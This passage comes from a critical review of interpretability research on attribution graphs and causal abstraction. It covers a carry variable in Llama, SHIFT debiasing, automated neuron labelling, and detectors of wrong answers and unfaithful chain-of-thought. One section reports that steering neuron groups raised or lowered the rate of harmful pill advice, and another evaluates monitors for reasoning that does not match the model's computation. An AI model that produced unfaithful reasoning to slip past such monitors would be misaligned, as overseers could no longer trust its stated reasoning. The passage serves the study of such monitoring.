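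To interpret the map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the plane of those two numbers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it didn't change the answer. The answer changed by 10 only along the other diagonal. When they applied the same analysis to ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the cases lined up with the direction that changed the answer, as one would expect of a variable that the model uses.

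They could also link the carry direction to changes in the answer other than 10. This is strong evidence against the match, because carrying a 1 can only change a sum by 10. Llama must still take carrying into account somewhere, since it gets 99.1% of the sums right, but the match doesn't show where.

Proving that two directions are unrelated in general is harder, because a direction that looks inactive at one layer could still affect a later step. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of causal independence is informal. They also mention an earlier dispute over similar cases, in which Wu and colleagues argued that using directions the network ignores doesn't necessarily make an intervention misleading.

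### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the non-linear result by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense. We can use the map to control the network as the algorithm predicts, which would be enough if control were all we wanted. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

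They give an example without any neural network. One circuit solves the equality task in two steps, by comparing each pair and then comparing the answers. A second circuit also compares the first pair, but separately calculates the final answer from all four objects in a single step. We can translate the second circuit into the first, because its two results together determine whether the last pair is equal. However, to set the translated variable for the first pair to "equal", we have to fix one value in the second circuit and also replace its function for the final answer with one that depends only on the last pair. The interventions match, but they involve rebuilding the second circuit, and most people would hesitate to say that it used the two-step method.

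In their view, a good explanation also lets us predict cases beyond those already studied. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she uses the two-step method. If she can also tell up arrows from down arrows, she should succeed with arrows too. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A match between a network and an algorithm should support the same kind of prediction, but probably won't if the variables have little to do with how the network works. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

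This is a better standard than the score on interchange interventions alone, because it requires something that the map's training didn't guarantee. But Geiger, Harding and Icard understate the problem when they emphasise how hard it was to learn the non-linear maps. In the equality task, training the map failed for an algorithm that only copies the first object, but succeeded almost perfectly for the other two algorithms. It also succeeded in the untrained language models.

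A false account can also predict new examples correctly if they are too similar to the old ones. The false carry variable passed its test on sums that the map hadn't seen in training. The model's ordinary answers can't expose the variable either, because any correct method of adding gives the same answers. A more demanding test is to remove the variable, since a model that relies on it should then make mistakes. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map had found, Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. They caution that other parts of the model may have compensated, so the small drop is strong evidence against the variable but not proof.

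## What have people been able to do with these graphs?

Researchers can also judge a graph by using it for a task with a measurable result, such as correcting a biased classifier or predicting which answers are wrong. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the graph plausible. But a task may use only part of the graph, so a good result doesn't necessarily support the rest.

### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

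The clearest example is SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues that uses a sparse feature circuit to correct a classifier. The classifier was a layer of weights trained on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every example right using gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

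SHIFT has four steps:

1. Build a circuit of the features that affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. It had 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most and at its direct effects on the model's output, and decide whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma ones.
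3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

No step requires labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors, which most methods for removing this kind of bias need. The table gives accuracy on the test data in percent. "Gender" is how often the answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so 50 means no reliance on gender. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

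| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
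| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Without retraining, SHIFT on Gemma did much worse than concept bottleneck probing, where the classifier sees only how closely a text matches a list of concepts. Retraining on biased data didn't bring back the reliance on gender, so the ablation must have removed most of the gender information that the classifier could use.

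Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. Even using balanced labels to choose the neurons worked poorly, since the neurons that carried information about gender also helped identify the profession.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about how much the human judgement contributed. The random features apparently came from the whole autoencoder, since removing them changed almost nothing. A stricter control would remove features chosen at random from within the circuit. A random 55 of the 67 Pythia features would include about 45 of those people rejected, and a random 43 of the 46 Gemma features would include about 40.

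SHIFT also uses only the nodes of the graph. People judged each feature separately before removing it, so the edges could all have been wrong without affecting the result. The regression by Yin and colleagues, which chose features without a circuit search, beat SHIFT in their own comparison.

### Having a language model read the graph

A person can judge 67 features, but many graphs are larger. Gemma's verb-agreement circuit has 223 nodes, which allow up to 24,753 edges even if every edge runs forward. Marks and colleagues also sorted ordinary text into thousands of narrow behaviours and built a circuit for each, but they did not label these circuits. The few they examined were informative. For example, the circuit for continuing a numbered sequence, which had looked like one behaviour, combined general features for "what comes next" with features that copy a number from earlier in the text.

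Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the interpretation of these graphs. They built graphs of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and described each neuron by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token. Researchers usually label a neuron based on the words near the places where it is most active, but Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain neurons well only in the first three layers.

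To group neurons, they calculate the similarity of two neurons on each prompt as

2AC / (A + C),

where A is the cosine similarity of their input lists and C that of their output lists, with negative values set to 0. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, C is 0 and so is the result. A simple average of A and C could still put them together. When Arora and colleagues made 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs for a standard clustering method.

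A language model then writes 20 candidate descriptions of what each group responds to, and 20 of what it promotes. A second model, or a second call to the same one, predicts the group's scores from each description alone. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores.

Arora and colleagues first tested the descriptions on eight hand-made groups for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.779 for an expert's descriptions and 0.774 for the model's. For outputs, it was 0.648 for the expert's and 0.812 for the model's. The model had an advantage because it could keep the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison.

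They then ran the whole method with 64 groups. Normally the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled as the first token of a capital city made the model answer "Texas" instead. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect.

Arora and colleagues conclude that their automatic analysis matches the earlier manual one. The two main steps reappear, but the researchers don't report how much the automatic groups overlap with the manual ones. When they ablated the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" remained the top answer, whereas suppressing the manual "Texas" group had changed the top answer. The earlier test allowed stronger interventions, so the comparison isn't exact.

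In their second application, they studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. They built graphs for more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. A language model judged 28% of the answers to the original prompt harmful. The table shows what happened when they switched five of the groups off or doubled their activations, with 50 answers in each case. It also gives the correlation across the variants between a group's attribution and the rate of harmful answers.

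| Label | Correlation | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The groups clearly affect the model's behaviour. Switching off either of the top two had the effect its correlation suggested, but switching off any of the other three had the opposite effect. For example, removing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but it eliminated that advice. Someone who relied on these labels to make the model safer would have made some wrong changes.

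### Explaining graphs to non-specialists

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a website that explains such analyses in ordinary language. A model that can read images uses a picture of the graph and a summary of its data to describe how information flows. The graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2.

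Eighteen computer science students used the site for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant, and Eidt and Feldhus infer that the site lowered the barrier for beginners.

The study can't establish this, because no group answered the questions without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so a real advantage for experts could easily go undetected. The interviews are more informative. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed participants, and many relied on the person running the session for context. Participants preferred a view that let them explore a small part of the graph at a time.

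An automatic check found errors in the written explanations:

| Explanation of | Claims checked | Claims that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 46 | 1 |
| Part of a circuit | 137 | 5 |
| Single features | 125 | 5 |

Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit results as "uniformly perfect", but 11 of the 308 claims failed. The true number of errors may be higher, because the model that wrote the explanations also picked out the claims to check and judged the less numerical ones. In one published example, it accepted a statement about what the early layers do partly because this was "a well-established general principle", which is not evidence about that particular graph. The check also compares the text only with the graph, so an explanation can pass even if the graph misrepresents OLMo.

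### Graph shape as a sign of a wrong answer

Some researchers measure a graph's shape, rather than reading the graph, and train a classifier to predict from the measurements whether the model has made a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this for single steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their classifier scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school maths problems, while the best alternative for each scored 0.76 and 0.63. If set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in the school problems. The signs of an error differed between kinds of task.

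*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to systems that fetch documents and give them to a language model along with the question. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. They merged features by token, so each edge joins two tokens. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more edges, while graphs for wrong answers were more fragmented and depended more on a single hub.

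For each dataset, they trained and tuned a detector on 500 graphs and tested it on another 500, half of them from wrong answers. On average, the detector was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. This may be a relative improvement, since elsewhere they call a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% "a 9% improvement".

The comparison is weak in any case, because the only baseline was self-judgement, which had no training, while the detector learned from labelled examples. Because the nodes are tokens, the shape of a graph can also depend on the length of the text, so a classifier given only the length would be a useful control. Guo and colleagues say that they detect "unfaithful" answers, but another language model labelled the answers only as correct or incorrect, so a correct guess without support in the documents would count as faithful.

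Guo and colleagues also used the graphs to design an intervention. When the model answered incorrectly, its early layers did less to relate the words of the question to one another and drew on the documents too soon. The researchers therefore strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents in the early layers, and strengthened the link between the question and the answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is a practical gain, but it is unclear how much the graphs helped, because the intervention was not compared with other ways of adjusting attention.

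### Written reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A language model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, which here means that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect this with a method called CIE-Scorer:

1. For each sentence of the reasoning, pick a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
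2. Build a small attribution graph from those tokens, and use a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers.
3. Make a second list for the sentence by averaging the model's activations over it.
4. Connect the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of list, and measure the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The test used reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, taken from four sets of questions. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that the method flags.

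| Questions | Accuracy | Best other method | F1 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7 | 76.2 |

The other methods include using a language model as a judge, altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and Zhao and colleagues' classifier, which scored 68.0% on TruthfulQA and 63.0% on AQuA but ran out of memory on the other two datasets.

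CIE-Scorer was the best method throughout, but its margins in F1 are small and the figures should be read with some caution. Shen and colleagues claim a 5.4-point gain in accuracy on AQuA, but their table shows 3.3, and a second table appears to swap the AQuA and HLE-Bio results. Most of the other methods' accuracies on TruthfulQA are consistent with a test set of 90 cases, where a ten-point gain would mean classifying nine more cases correctly. A detector trained on one set of questions sometimes worked well on another, but usually not when either set was AQuA.

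The distance also does not directly measure a mismatch between words and computation. Both lists of numbers come from inside the model, and training on the human labels adjusts them until they are far apart in unfaithful cases. The detector could succeed by using anything in the graphs that correlates with those labels.

### Why incorrect edges can still be useful

A detector can work with incorrect graphs, as long as they differ between right and wrong answers. In the small network, the transcoder that reads only d gives a wrong graph. But the graph's edges are active when x is 1 and inactive when x is 0, so a detector could predict the output perfectly by counting the active edges.

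The shape measures can also stay the same when the edges are wrong. Reversing every arrow in Guo and colleagues' graphs would not change the length of the longest path, the average number of edges per node, the density or the share of unconnected triples, so a detector based on these four measures would work just as well on the reversed graphs.

Some of the measures don't involve edges. Zhao and colleagues include the model's confidence in its next token and the number of active features. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which predicts whether generated code is correct, also counts error nodes. These could be more common on unusual text, where mistakes may be more likely.

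Graphs that aren't meant to show causation can also help detect wrong answers. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used correlations between neurons to detect answers not grounded in the input, and did better than classifiers given only the text. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) used attention weights and found bottlenecks in the graphs of false answers, although the exact signs differed between three model families.

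*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on realistic tasks, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs, and found that no single measure of graph structure sorted the failures into clear types. This doesn't contradict the other results, since a trained classifier can combine many weak measures, but it makes it harder to tell from a graph's shape what went wrong.

Researchers could test whether a detector relies on the edges by shuffling them while keeping the nodes, retraining the detector and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Even a large loss would show only that the edges carry information about mistakes. To show that part of the graph causes a mistake, researchers have to change that part in the model, as Zhao and colleagues did when they corrected some faulty reasoning by intervening on individual features.
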